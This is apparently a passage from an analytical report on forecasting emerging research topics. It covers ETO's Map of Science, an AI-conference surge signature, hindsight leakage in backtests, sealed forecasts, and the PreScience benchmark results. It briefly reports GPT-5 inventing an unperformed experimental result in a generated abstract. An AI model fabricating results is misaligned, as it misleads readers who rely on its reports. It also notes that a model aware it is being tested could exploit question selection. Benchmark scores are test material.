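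CSET put forecasts of this kind into the *Map of Science*, a public tool run by its Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO). The tool sorts hundreds of millions of publications into more than 91,000 clusters, and users can filter for those with predicted extreme growth. The underlying collection includes preprints, and CSET's *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* lists arXiv among its six sources.

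ETO's *Predicting Areas of Extreme Growth with the Map of Science* reports that the original model's precision in use was only about 10%. A detector's CSI cannot exceed its precision, so the model's CSI was at most about 10%, even if it caught every cluster that grew. That is far below the 25% bar and below the 17% that Rahkovsky and colleagues had found for earlier years.

At a precision of 10%, an analyst who followed up ten of the model's flags could expect about nine to be wrong. The improvement over picking clusters at random depends on the base rate. In the data that ETO used to build a replacement, just under 9% of clusters had extreme growth, so 10% precision is barely better than chance. In the Scopus study, the base rate for large clusters was about 4%, which would make the same precision more than twice as good as chance.

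The replacement is a neural network that uses 141 features of each cluster, including past publication counts, document types (such as preprints and review articles), the number of international collaborations and the cluster's age. ETO considered improving the old formula, since a formula with few terms is easier to explain, but chose the network for what it calls "huge gains in predictive power". IARPA had wanted every nomination to come with evidence and arguments, which are harder to provide for a network with 141 inputs.

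ETO trained the network on forecasts for 2015 to 2022, whose outcomes were known by the end of 2025. Clusters with extreme growth were rare, so ETO repeated them in the training data. Otherwise, the network could have achieved high accuracy without flagging any clusters. ETO then tested the network on the 20% of clusters it had kept out of training.

But the test clusters come from the same years as the training clusters. Suppose that after 2022, excitement over language models caused many young clusters with a high share of preprints to grow. The network could learn this pattern from the 80% of clusters it trained on and apply it successfully to the other 20%. In actual use, it has to forecast growth from 2026 to 2028, when a different sort of cluster may grow. It would be harder to train on early years and predict later ones, and the gains would probably look smaller.

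The clusters also change slowly. According to ETO's *Documentation* for the cluster data, ETO forms the clusters using only papers more than 1,000 days old and last redrew them in 2025, so the boundaries are based on papers from about 2022 or earlier. ETO adds each newer paper to the cluster it is most strongly connected to. One cluster now flagged for extreme growth, "Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Space Exploration", is presumably an older cluster that recent papers have filled.

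This is a problem for anyone looking for combinations of techniques. When researchers join two lines of work, the Map may at first split their papers between two old clusters or put them all in one. The Map also does not record how clusters branch or merge over time, according to ETO's *Documentation*. ETO recently began to use the wording of titles and abstracts as well as citations because, as *Big changes to the Map of Science* explains, citations alone had sometimes grouped papers on wildly different subjects. Clusters with a clearer theme should be easier to interpret, but they will not reveal a combination any sooner.

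### A signature for surging AI topics

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, built a detector that covers only AI research. They collected the 80,814 papers that five leading AI conferences accepted between 2017 and 2025, and used a language model to extract keywords. They argue that major topics stay marginal for years and then surge within one to three years, and they compare this to a phase transition such as water freezing. Fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword containing "language model" until 2022, but 944 did in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, grew more steadily.

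The conferences grew eightfold over the same period, so part of every rise comes from the growth of the field. Dividing each count by that year's accepted papers gives a different picture:

| Topic | First count | Count in 2025 | Growth in count | Share of papers | Growth in share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 944 (2023) | 3,720 | 3.9 times | 7.8% to 18.8% | 2.4 times |
| Diffusion models | 128 (2022) | 2,101 | 16.4 times | 1.5% to 10.6% | 7.2 times |
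| Reinforcement learning | 138 (2017) | 1,202 | 8.7 times | 5.6% to 6.1% | 1.1 times |

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, surged in both number of papers and share of conference papers. Reinforcement learning's share hardly rose in eight years, and its number of papers grew steadily almost entirely because the conferences grew.

Khanbayov and Kurban's early-warning signature has four criteria, and a topic must meet all of them:

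- The keyword first reached three papers a year within the last three years.
- Its count grew at least 2.5 times in one of the last two years.
- It appeared at three or more of the five conferences.
- It had between 5 and 300 papers in the latest year.

They applied the signature to 2022 and counted a topic as having "exploded" if its yearly paper count in any year from 2023 to 2025 was at least three times its 2022 count. Of the 223 topics with ten or more papers in 2022, 30 exploded. The signature produced 19 hits, 52 false alarms and 11 misses, and correctly left 141 topics unflagged. Its precision is 27% (19/71), its recall is 63% (19/30), and its CSI is 23% (19/82), just under the 25% bar.

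The signature contains some information. With a base rate of 13.5%, 71 flags placed at random would give a CSI of about 10%, and flagging all 223 topics would give 13.5%. But the sample is small. If the topics were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the precision would run from about 18% to 38%.

An explosion is also a smaller change than the word suggests. Khanbayov and Kurban's threshold depends on the overall growth of the field, although they say it does not. The five conferences accepted 2.27 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022, so a topic that kept its share would have more than doubled. To triple, it needed to raise its share by 32%, or 9.8% a year, which is not far from the 8% of Klavans and colleagues. Between 2019 and 2022, when the conferences grew more slowly, a topic would have had to raise its share by 87% to triple.

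Whether federated learning, a way of training a model without pooling everyone's data, counts as a fast-growing topic depends on how growth is defined. It was one of the signature's false alarms because it peaked at 2.5 times its 2022 count. ETO's *Hot research topics in AI and cybersecurity* calls it an extreme-growth field and cites a cluster with 5,020 papers in five years. The Map covers all of science and a different period, so both statements can be true. An analyst using both tools would have to decide which definition mattered for the decision at hand.

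The test was also not entirely blind, because Khanbayov and Kurban knew what some of the surges had looked like when they decided what to measure. They set the thresholds using only data from 2017 to 2021, but they derived the criteria from five well-known successes: transformers, diffusion models, large language models, and two methods for reconstructing three-dimensional scenes, neural radiance fields and Gaussian splatting. Large language models, diffusion models and Gaussian splatting had most or all of their surge after 2022, in the years of the test.

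It is hard to tell how much this helped. Their ranking of popular topics lists "large language model" and "large language models" separately, and does the same with diffusion models. If all four labels were among the 19 hits, removing them would reduce precision to 22% and CSI to 19%.

The test included only topics with at least ten papers in 2022, so it excluded Gaussian splatting, which emerged at the conferences in 2024. It presumably also excluded retrieval-augmented generation, which lets a language model look up documents before it answers and which grew from one paper in 2023 to 97 in 2025. The recall of 63% therefore covers only topics that were already visible in 2022. In this test, the signature could not catch any topics that grew from almost nothing, which are the ones that people doing the monitoring would most like to catch.

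The first criterion, which requires a new keyword, causes a different kind of miss. It excluded interpretability research, which grew 4.4 times, and generative models, which grew 4.8 times, because both terms were in use before 2020. It also excludes reinforcement learning, however useful that becomes. Khanbayov and Kurban note that reinforcement learning's growth sped up in 2024 and 2025, and suggest that researchers were using it to train language models to reason and to follow human preferences. When an old technique becomes important because it is combined with a newer one, the criterion misses it unless the combination gets its own name.

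Conference counts also lag behind research because papers take time to be accepted. The preprint that made diffusion models practical appeared in June 2020, and the number of diffusion papers at the five conferences reached 128 in 2022. Anyone could download the image generator Stable Diffusion in August of that year, before the last of the five conferences had met. A warning based on the full 2022 counts would have come before the 2023 surge in papers, but after the capability was publicly available.

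For 2025 the signature flags 126 topics. If its precision stays at 27%, about 34 of them will triple by 2028. The strongest candidates include multimodal language models (from 12 papers in 2024 to 67 in 2025), reasoning (47 to 216), retrieval-augmented generation (22 to 97), language-model agents (12 to 51) and world models, which predict how an environment will change (10 to 40). Four overlapping keywords for agents all meet the criteria, so the list contains fewer than 126 separate ideas. The flag on reasoning may correctly predict growth in the number of papers, but it came too late to warn of the first models trained to reason, which companies had been selling since 2024.

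### Fixed thresholds in a flood of papers

A monitor could try to avoid the conference delay by applying the same signature to arXiv, but the growth in submissions there would distort several of the signature's criteria. The sixfold rise in submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence section, spread evenly over two years, is growth of √6, or about 2.45 times a year. The signature's threshold for acceleration is 2.5, so a topic would pass if its share of the section rose by only about 2% in a year.

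Many topics would match the signature without any gain in share. The section probably grew unevenly, since arXiv's total submissions rose faster in the second year than in the first. If the section grew by a factor of 2.2 in the first year, it must have grown by a factor of more than 2.7 in the second. The signature requires fast growth in only one of the last two years, so every topic that held its share would meet that criterion.

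The size limits would also fail. A topic with 60 papers a year that grew only as fast as the section would have more than 360 two years later, and the signature would reject it as too established. An obscure old term that used to appear in one paper a year would appear in six, passing three for the first time and so counting as new. Ghaemmaghami and colleagues had warned that such absolute thresholds are risky because they depend on the size of the data set.

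Measuring each topic as a share of the section's papers would remove most of these errors, but not those caused by papers with little substance on already fashionable topics. These papers raise a topic's share just as real research does, and they may do so most in the topics that a detector is already likely to flag.

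## Testing a detector without hindsight and deciding when to act on it

Developers usually test a detector on past papers. For example, they give it papers from 2018 and earlier, let it flag topics, and compare the flags with what had happened by 2021. This can take a day, whereas testing real forecasts over the same span would take three years. However, information from after 2018 can slip into the test (known as future leakage), and the developer can keep adjusting the detector until it gets the known answers right.

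Removing every paper dated after 2018 doesn't prevent leakage, because databases keep adding and relabelling old papers. The older map of science that Klavans and colleagues used began with 2.17 million papers from 2012. Later updates added about 247,000 more papers from that year (11%), which a forecaster working in 2013 could not have counted. Later citations can also help determine which cluster an old paper belongs to. PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, also adds new subject headings to old papers. One heading introduced in 2019 now appears on papers from 2006, so a detector that looks for the first use of a heading could seem to have spotted that subject 13 years before the heading existed.

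If a detector uses a language model, the model's training data may include information about the outcome. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) points out that this can happen even if the test question never appeared in the training data. Web search can also reveal later events, even with a date filter. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives examples of search results with the wrong date, and of an article about the US Electoral College that was relevant to the query only because of what happened on 6 January 2021. The choice of questions can also reveal answers. Few people in 2019 would have asked whether diffusion models were about to take over image generation, so a model that detects it is being tested could treat the question's inclusion as evidence that they did.

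Strict cut-off dates, which benchmarks such as PreScience use, prevent much of this leakage, but they don't stop a developer from trying many methods and reporting the best. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (Gracia, 2026) measured this effect on its own detector of growing biomedical topics. The detector found 88 successful topics when Gracia chose the best combination of methods after seeing the scores, and 82 when he repeated the procedure without looking at them.

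People also tend to remember hits and forget false alarms. Gracia's detector, run on old data, dates the rise of the hepatitis C drug sofosbuvir to July 2011, 29 months before US regulators approved it. He warns that this case "demonstrates nothing" because he chose it for being famous. The 29-month lead is also uncertain, since other reasonable ways of calculating it give as little as seven months.

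Gracia searched public sources in September 2026 and found no company or public programme that had published an evaluation of its own past lists of emerging topics. ETO came close by admitting that its first growth model was only about 10% precise in use, but it did not publish the flags behind that figure.

### Fixing the terms in advance

Gracia's remedy is to treat a forecast as a bet and to fix its terms before anyone can know the result. On 30 June of year Y, the forecaster freezes the set of eligible topics and picks twenty of them. The fixed length matters because a forecaster who could keep lengthening the list would eventually include a success. If n(y) is the number of papers on a topic in year y, the topic is a "champion" when

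n(Y+3) ≥ 3 × n(Y−1) and n(Y+3) ≥ 100

and a "failure" when n(Y+3) ≤ 0.7 × n(Y−1). Any other topic gets no verdict. For a forecast made in 2017, a topic that grew from 40 papers in 2016 to 130 in 2020 would be a champion. One that grew from 20 to 70 would not, because it stayed below 100. Only 1.4% of the topics Gracia tracks become champions within three years, while 9.4% become failures.

The forecaster also commits to comparing the results with the number of champions and failures that twenty random picks from the same eligible topics would have produced. Counting failures too makes it harder to look good by picking volatile topics, because many of them shoot up but many others collapse.

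Finally, the forecaster seals the list. A standard function called SHA-256 turns the file into a short code that would change if even one letter of the file changed. Gracia uses a timestamping service to record the codes in the Bitcoin blockchain, a public ledger that is extremely hard to rewrite. When the verdict is due, he will publish the lists so that anyone can recalculate the codes and confirm that he has not altered the lists.

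A seal proves only that a list existed by a certain date. A forecaster could seal a hundred lists and later open only the one that did best, so he also needs to announce in advance how many there are and which ones count. Gracia has announced six, five of them for the same starting date, and says that only the last two test exactly the program behind his published results. He has also written down what he will conclude if those lists match the earlier results, if they only beat chance, or if they fail to beat it. Outsiders cannot confirm from the public record that he has sealed no others.

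### Eighty-five champions, compared with what?

Gracia tested his detector on lists of twenty topics for each year from 2017 to 2022, or 120 places in all.

| How the 120 places were filled | Champions | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all tracked topics | 1.8 | 10.3 |
| By burst detection from all tracked topics | 45 | 10 |
| At random from the detector's own candidates | 26.7 | 15.1 |
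| By Gracia's detector | 85 | 3 |

The detector found 47 times as many champions as a random choice from all topics, but only 3.2 times as many as a random choice from its own candidates. It first narrows the tracked topics to a set of candidates, which raises the share of champions from 1.4% to about 22%. It then ranks the candidates, and 71% of those at the top are champions. A company selling such a detector could truthfully advertise the 47-fold figure, even though most of that advantage comes from discarding topics that were unlikely to triple. Gracia judges his detector by the stricter comparison.

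Burst detection found 45 champions without Gracia's filter. It might do considerably better if it could choose from the same candidates as his detector. Prospective users would most want to see that comparison, but Gracia withholds the results because they could help others rebuild the filter. He reports that none of the 262 statistics he tried, alone or in pairs, came close to his detector. Without the counts, it is hard to tell how much of the detector's success depends on its secret parts.

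Some of Gracia's checks are reassuring. He randomly reshuffled the verdicts 20,000 times and each time kept whichever of his methods scored best. That method never found more than 47 champions, so trying many methods is very unlikely to explain all 85. He also changed the definitions of champion and failure in nine ways, such as requiring topics to double or quadruple instead of triple. The detector still found between 2.5 and 5 times as many champions as chance.

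The same topic can appear in several years, and the 85 champions have only 63 different names, so there is less evidence than 120 independent places would provide. The short lists also missed many champions. Gracia reports that lengthening the lists from twenty places to sixty nearly doubled the share they included of the champions among the candidates. Because that share cannot exceed 100%, the twenty-place lists cannot have included much more than half.

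The larger reservation is that Gracia developed the detector over several months while he could see the verdicts for 2017 to 2022. At one point he validated a revision using data up to 2025 for every forecast year, so the revised detector evaluated topics from 2021 using data that showed the later decline of COVID-19 research. Without that information, the revision did far worse than the version it was meant to improve. He had already sealed a list made with the revision, and he has left that list unchanged. Others probably make the same mistake without noticing, since even someone designing a protocol against hindsight made it.

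Gracia is the study's only author and has a financial interest in Loxyn, the French company that sells the detector's lists. He has not published how the detector works, so outsiders cannot rebuild it. It is used on biomedical papers, and he cautions that it may not work as well on anything else. He reports that it dates the rise of large language models to 2019 when applied to a general index of science, but he picked that example because the answer was already known.

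The verdict rule also measures only growth in papers. Gracia tested whether an early rise in papers about a drug predicted whether the drug would survive, using 109 drugs that survived and 16 that did not. A strong early signal was no more common among the survivors. The estimate is rough because so few of the drugs failed, but the result gives no reason to think a rush of papers shows which techniques will work.

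The sealed lists will provide better evidence. Gracia will judge five of them in early 2029 and the sixth in early 2030. If his past results hold up, a list of twenty should contain about 14 champions, compared with four or five by chance. If topics were independent, chance would produce nine or more only about 2% of the time, so even one list could be informative. But Gracia sealed the lists rather late, the first five 14 to 15 months after their starting date, when the papers of 2025 were already public, and the sixth after about three months.

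### Forecasts about AI that somebody could score

Klavans and colleagues said they looked forward to scoring their ten AI topics for 2018 once they had data through 2021. Gracia looked for that scoring and did not find it. Two of the researchers published a follow-up, *Data for "An Improved Practical Approach to Forecasting Exceptional Growth in Research"* (Boyack and Klavans, 2022), but it covers forecasts that start from 2016, so it does not show how well the 2018 forecasts did. Anyone with access to the same database and clusters could still score them.

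Khanbayov and Kurban's list for 2026 to 2028 will be easier to check because they have published their data and code. Under the rule from their earlier test, a topic would count as a hit if it reached a set number of papers in at least one of the three years: 648 for reasoning, 120 for world models, and 126 for state space models, an alternative to the transformer. Khanbayov and Kurban also suggest that reasoning could reach 500 or more papers a year. If it peaked at 550, that projection would be right but the topic would count as a false alarm, so scorers should choose a rule beforehand.

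ETO's Map of Science also flags clusters for 2026 to 2028, including one on vision-language models that control robots. ETO reruns its model whenever it updates the data, so the flags can change. A fair test in 2029 would need a copy of today's flags.

### When an alert is worth acting on

A detector can be wrong most of the time and still be useful, as the storm forecasts showed. Suppose a precaution costs C and would avoid a loss L if the event occurred. If the event has probability p, acting saves pL on average, so it pays to act when

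p > C/L

Khanbayov and Kurban's signature produced 19 hits in 71 alerts, a precision (p) of about 27%. Acting on an alert is therefore worthwhile if the loss avoided when the alert is correct is more than 71/19, or about 3.7, times the cost of acting. Across the 95% confidence interval for the precision, this threshold ranges from about 2.6 to 5.6 times the cost.

The same test shows when the alerts stop mattering. The signature left 152 topics unflagged, and 11 of them grew explosively anyway. If the loss avoided is more than 152/11, or about 14 times the cost, it pays to take the precaution for those topics as well. The net benefit of each policy, in multiples of C, would have been:

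| Loss avoided per event | Act on no topics | Act on the 71 alerts | Act on all 223 topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × C | 0 | −14 | −133 |
| 10 × C | 0 | +119 | +77 |
| 20 × C | 0 | +309 | +377 |

The detector is therefore most useful when the loss is between about 4 and 14 times the cost. Someone who fears a catastrophe and has a cheap precaution should take it for every topic on the list. If there isn't enough staff or money to cover every topic at once, alerts would still help by showing where to start.

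A tripling of conference papers harms nobody by itself, but these calculations treat such an explosion as the harmful event. For an AI capability, p must be the probability that the capability appears and the precaution comes in time to help. If only one explosion in ten led to such a capability, p would fall to 2.7%, and the loss avoided would have to be at least about 37 times the cost to justify acting. No test described so far has measured how often explosions lead to such capabilities.

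Cheap responses are easier to justify under this kind of uncertainty. At a probability of 27%, spending $20,000 to prepare a test for a possible new capability is worthwhile if it avoids a loss of at least about $75,000, whereas delaying a product at a cost of $20 million would have to avoid a loss of at least about $75 million.

Asking experts to look at a few flagged topics takes even less effort. Probasco and Schoeberl (2024), in *Staying Current with Emerging Technology Trends*, tried this with research linked to the US Department of Defense. They began with 34,387 clusters that contained such papers and used growth, citations and subject matter to choose no more than 20, the most they thought experts could review. AI researchers who had worked with the department then discussed what the research might lead to. Probasco and Schoeberl do not think data alone can predict scientific revolutions,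 and they used the data only to decide what the experts should discuss.

An inexpensive response, such as running a test, can also provide evidence for a more expensive one. Suppose the 19 hits had been real capabilities, and a team had prepared a test that came out positive for 90% of them and for 10% of the 52 false alarms. About 17 of the 22 positive results would have been correct, so an expensive precaution taken after a positive result would have been worthwhile if it avoided a loss at least about 1.3 times its cost. But preparing and running the test uses up lead time, so testing first works best for precautions that take weeks to put in place. Precautions that take years may have to start while the alert is still probably wrong.

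## Predicting which known techniques will be combined

A detector that counts papers can flag a topic only after some papers on it have appeared. To give an earlier warning, a monitor could look for known techniques that nobody has combined yet and try to predict which ones researchers will soon combine.

The best-known success of this kind came from medicine. Some papers had reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and others that patients with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulatory disorder, tend to have unusually viscous blood. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson connected the two findings, which nobody had done before, and suggested that fish oil might help these patients. A small clinical trial later found some benefit. Gracia describes the general pattern as one in which some papers establish that A affects B, others establish that B affects C, and nobody has written that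 A may affect C. Researchers have searched medical databases for such gaps for decades.

The pattern applies less well to AI. A chain of causes links fish oil to Raynaud's, so the papers give a reason to expect an effect. Two training techniques that each improve a model may improve it further when combined, but they may also fix the same weakness or interfere with each other.

In 2013 Brian Uzzi and colleagues measured how often papers cited each pair of journals together and compared this with how often the pair would occur if citations were shuffled at random. Papers that cited mostly familiar pairs but included a few unusual ones were about twice as likely as average to become highly cited. This makes monitoring harder, because most of a promising paper looks ordinary, and a forecast of likely combinations would give a low rank to the unusual pairs that matter.

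The literature can still point to good candidates. Gracia describes how Tshitoyan and colleagues trained a program on 3.3 million materials science abstracts and had it suggest thermoelectric materials, which turn heat into electricity. Researchers were eight times as likely to study one of its top fifty candidates for this purpose within five years as to study a random material. The ratio fell to three when the comparison included only materials with a non-zero band gap, which excludes metals. Both figures measure what researchers chose to study, which is easier to predict than what will work.

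### Link prediction on a small network

Most attempts to forecast combinations start from a network of concepts, in which two concepts are linked if they appear together in the title or abstract of at least one paper. Link prediction means estimating which unlinked pairs will later become linked.

Imagine a network with five concepts: language models, human feedback, summarisation, dialogue and robot control. Five papers have linked language models to summarisation and dialogue, and human feedback to summarisation, dialogue and robot control. Five of the ten possible pairs are still unconnected.

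The next step is to score those five. One simple score counts the neighbours that two concepts share, since researchers who already work on the same problems are likely to meet. Another multiplies the two concepts' link counts, since popular concepts tend to attract more links.

| Unconnected pair | Shared neighbours | Links multiplied |
|---|---|---|
| Language models and human feedback | 2 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
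| Summarisation and dialogue | 2 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| Summarisation and robot control | 1 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| Dialogue and robot control | 1 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| Language models and robot control | 0 | 2 × 1 = 2 |

Suppose that over the next three years only language models and human feedback gain a link. The usual measure of success is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen pair that gains a link was ranked above a randomly chosen pair that doesn't, with ties counting as half. Multiplying links puts the right pair above all four others, for an AUC of 100%. Counting shared neighbours puts it above three and level with one, for an AUC of 87.5%. Random guessing would give 50%.

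A paper that combines two techniques creates the same link between them as a paper that compares them or merely mentions both. The network also cannot show whether anyone has combined three techniques, because one paper about all three creates the same triangle of links as three papers that each cover one pair.

In *Predicting the Future of AI with AI*, Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues (2022) built a network of this type from 143,000 AI papers on arXiv. It has 64,719 concepts and about 17.9 million links, under 1% of the 2.1 billion possible pairs. Using lists of 10 million unconnected pairs, they tested how well ten methods, several from a public competition, predicted which pairs would connect within one, three or five years. The best AUC was 93%, and it exceeded 99.5% for pairs that at least three papers later connected. They checked for leaked and duplicated data but could not explain why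 these links were so predictable.

Part of the explanation may be that some phrases connect with nearly everything. The ten best-connected concepts include "neural network" and "deep learning", but also "real world", "experimental result" and "large scale". A program that predicts a new technique will share an abstract with "experimental result" will nearly always be right, but the prediction is uninformative. Adding up the links that two concepts already had worked better than some of the machine-learning methods.

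Krenn and colleagues acknowledge that a predicted link "does not say anything about the potential importance and impact" of the connection, and that the easiest links to predict may not be surprising. Their purpose also differed from early warning. In the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light's *Artificial intelligence predicts the future of artificial intelligence research*, Krenn says he hopes to build something like an artificial muse for scientists. Scientists would lose almost nothing by ignoring its bad suggestions.

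### Why a good ranking can give few correct alarms

Gu and Krenn (2024), in *Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs*, tried to predict which new pairs of concepts would matter, using citations as a rough measure of impact. They took 37,960 concepts from optics and quantum physics and, for each pair, added up the citations of every paper that mentioned both. They trained a neural network on pairs that were unconnected in 2016, using the citations those pairs had received by 2019. The network then ranked 10 million pairs that were unconnected in 2019, and they compared the ranking with citations up to 2022.

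The AUC was above 0.9 for most citation thresholds, and 0.948 for pairs that gained at least 100 citations. Much of this performance probably comes from predicting whether a pair will connect at all. A pair that no paper mentions gets no citations, so the neural network can classify it correctly without predicting impact. When Gu and Krenn gave a neural network only one of the 141 inputs, a measure of how similar the two concepts' positions are in the knowledge graph, it still reached 0.888.

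They also ran a harder test, in which every pair did connect and the network had to separate pairs with at least 100 citations from those with five or fewer. The AUC on the later data was only a little over 0.67. Given one pair of each kind, the network would rank the more cited one higher about two times in three, compared with one in two by chance. The test left out pairs with 6 to 99 citations, which would have been harder to classify.

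A network can have a high AUC even if very few of its alarms are correct, because AUC does not depend on how rare the successes are. For a threshold of ten citations, Gu and Krenn report an AUC of 0.94 and give one setting at which the network catches 83% of the successful pairs and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. They also report that the 10 million pairs gained an average of 0.029 citations each, so at most 0.29% of the pairs could have reached ten. At this setting, at most about 2.4% of the alarms were correct. Gu and Krenn then ranked the roughly 694 million pairs still unconnected in January 2023. At the same rates, the network would flag about 70 million of them.

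Nobody would read 70 million alarms, but the network does much better at the top of its list, where pairs gained more than a thousand times as many citations as the average pair. However, the pair it ranked highest in 2023 was "renewable energy" and "cancer cell", which Gu and Krenn call a "very high-risk bet". The pair may lead to a discovery, but it seems at least as likely that a well-cited paper about a new material will mention both among its possible uses.

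### Looking for topics before they have a name

Link prediction treats each pair separately. AUGUR, a system from the Open University, instead looks for groups of existing topics whose researchers are starting to work together more, on the theory that a new topic will grow out of them. In *AUGUR*, Salatino, Osborne and Motta (2018) say a topic is in its embryonic phase when researchers are already laying its foundations but have not agreed on a name.

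AUGUR measures how strongly two topics overlap in a given year. Suppose 100 papers cover one topic, 50 cover another and 10 cover both. The shared papers make up 10% of the first topic and 20% of the second, and AUGUR takes the harmonic mean of these, 13.3%. It repeats this for five consecutive years and fits a straight line to the results, whose slope is the overlap's growth rate. It then searches for triangles of topics with fast-growing overlaps, joins neighbouring triangles into clusters, and keeps the 15 fastest-growing links in each cluster.

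Salatino and colleagues tested AUGUR on 1,408 computer science topics that first reached five papers a year between 2000 and 2011. For each new topic, they listed 25 "ancestors", the existing topics that shared the most papers with it in its first five years. They counted an AUGUR cluster as correct if it resembled the ancestors of a topic that appeared in the next two years. With data up to 1999, 86% of the clusters matched a new topic, and 76% of the new topics matched a cluster.

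These scores depend heavily on what counts as a match. The researchers divided the number of topics that a cluster and a list of ancestors shared by the number that appeared in either, and counted a match if the result was at least 0.1. A cluster of 15 topics would match a list of 25 ancestors if they shared at least four topics, or at least seven if the threshold were 0.2. At a threshold of 0.2, AUGUR's precision for 1999 falls to 64% and its recall to 41%.

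Salatino and colleagues also added broader subject areas to both lists before comparing them, so that "linked data" could match through "semantic web". This raised recall for 2000 from 39% to 70%. AUGUR easily beat four other clustering methods, but these were weak baselines because most of them produced one enormous cluster and many tiny ones. A comparison with random clusters of the same size would have been more informative. The researchers do not trust the results after 2006 because their data for later years seem incomplete.

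AUGUR comes closer to what a monitor needs than counting papers does, because it can point to a part of the literature before the new topic has a label. But it outputs a list of the new topic's ancestors, with some relevant papers and authors, rather than a description of the topic itself. In the early 2000s, someone looking at a cluster containing grid computing, virtualisation and web services might have guessed that a new topic was about to emerge there, but they would still have had to come up with the idea of cloud computing themselves.

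### How the possibilities multiply

The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of techniques. A list of n topics contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples. For the 202 AI topics in the PreScience benchmark, that gives:

| Topics combined | Possible combinations |
|---|---|
| 2 | 20,301 |
| 3 | 1,353,400 |
| 4 | 67,331,650 |

These topics are broad. "Policy optimization" and "Instruction tuning", for example, each cover many techniques that researchers can apply in different orders and amounts. The 64,719 narrower concepts in Krenn and colleagues' network can form about 45 trillion triples.

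The task is less difficult than the raw numbers suggest, because an expert can dismiss most combinations immediately. Few people would worry about a combination of speaker diarization (working out who is talking in a recording), quantum machine learning and climate text analysis. But even if an expert could rule out 99% of the triples of those 202 topics this way, 13,534 would remain. Those would still be combinations of broad labels, and the expert would have to work out how anyone might combine the techniques.

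### PreScience

Ajith, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *PRESCIENCE*, tested several kinds of forecast on the same AI literature. They collected about 98,000 papers posted to arXiv between October 2023 and September 2025, along with earlier papers by the same authors and the papers this work built on. Forecasting methods could learn from the first year's papers and had to predict features of the second year's. An existing classifier had identified each paper's "influential references", the earlier papers most central to its contribution, which averaged about three per paper.

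In the task closest to predicting combinations, a system receives a new paper and ranks all earlier papers by how often later work will build on both. Ajith and colleagues used new papers from the first four months of the second year and counted the combinations that appeared in the following eight months. They excluded papers that nobody combined with anything, so they did not test whether the system could recognise such papers.

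They scored the rankings by R-precision and normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG). If later work combines a paper with R earlier ones, R-precision is the share of the system's first R choices that are correct. The nDCG score also gives credit for correct papers further down the ranking, with more credit for papers that are combined more often. Each correct paper's credit is divided by log₂(i + 1), where i is its position, so third place is worth half as much as first. Dividing the total by a perfect ranking's total gives a score between 0 and 1. If only one paper were correct, ranking it fifth would give a score of about 0.39.

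| Method | nDCG | R-precision |
|---|---|---|
| Rank papers by how often others have built on them | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Rank papers by similarity to the new paper | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Rank papers by similarity to its influential references | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5 with search tools (500 papers) | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Ranking program written by Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.38 | 0.19 |

Claude Opus 4.7 produced the best program by writing and testing ranking methods for 12 hours. About one in five of the program's first R choices was correct, which is far better than chance because it chose from hundreds of thousands of papers. But looking for papers similar to the new paper's own references achieved most of that score. The systems are mainly good at predicting that researchers will combine closely related papers.

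Another of the benchmark's tasks, predicting a paper's other authors from its first author, gave a similar result. The systems often identified the first author's previous collaborators, but almost never new ones. This is a serious gap if many unusual combinations of techniques come from people who have not worked together before.

For the topic-pair forecasts, Ajith and colleagues asked how the share of papers that covered both topics would change from the first year to the second. They measured success by R²:

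R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

A perfect forecast has an R² of 1, and predicting the actual average change for every pair has an R² of 0. The best method extended each pair's past trend in a straight line and scored 0.19, which means its typical error was only about 10% smaller than that from predicting the average. Forecasts from citations scored −2.74, much worse than predicting the average, although they had some success in identifying which pairs would grow more than others.

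The researchers tried only simple methods on this task, so better ones may well beat 0.19. But the test covered only the 4,334 of 20,301 possible pairs that had at least ten papers in one of the two years, which excluded all those that had barely started. A pair could also qualify because of its papers in the second year, which a real forecaster would not have known about.

### Knowing the ingredients

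The most informative result in PreScience comes from a task that gives the forecaster much more help. The forecaster receives a future paper's influential references and has to write that paper's title and abstract. A language model then scores the generated text from 1 to 10 for similarity to the real abstract, where 10 is a paraphrase.

| What the judge compared with the real paper | Score |
|---|---|
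| A random paper from the same section of arXiv | 1.27 |
| One of the influential references, copied unchanged | 4.31 |
| GPT-5's prediction | 5.64 |
| GPT-5's prediction, with tools to search earlier papers | 5.86 |
| A paraphrase of the real abstract | 10.00 |

The best system scored 5.86 when it was given the papers that the new paper would build on, while copying one of those papers scored 4.31. A monitor would have to find those papers first. When Ajith and colleagues gave systems only a paper's authors and asked them to identify its influential references, the best R-precision was 0.07.

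The scale is imperfect, so the gap between 4.31 and 5.86 is only a rough measure. The researchers meant a score of 1 to represent a typical influential reference, yet such references scored more than 4. GPT-5 also assigned the scores, including those for its own predictions. On a sample of 1,000 papers, it rated its predictions 1.36 points above the copied references, while Claude Opus 4.5 rated them only 0.60 points above. Human rankings agreed with the scores almost as well as with one another, but the rankers were the benchmark's own authors.

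GPT-5 scored higher, 6.89, when given every reference in the paper (about 35 on average), though on a slightly smaller sample. But a full reference list reveals a lot about the paper, including which data sets it used and which rival methods it compared. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer models may do better, although GPT-5.2 scored about the same.

In one of the published examples, the real paper, from September 2025, found a direction in a language model's internal activity that shows whether a question can be answered from the text provided. The search-assisted GPT-5, whose training data ended a year earlier, proposed nearly the same idea and scored 9. The references were a strong hint, since several were about how models represent truth or detect gaps in their knowledge. GPT-5's abstract also included an invented result, stating without any experiments that the method reduced made-up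 answers without losing correct ones.

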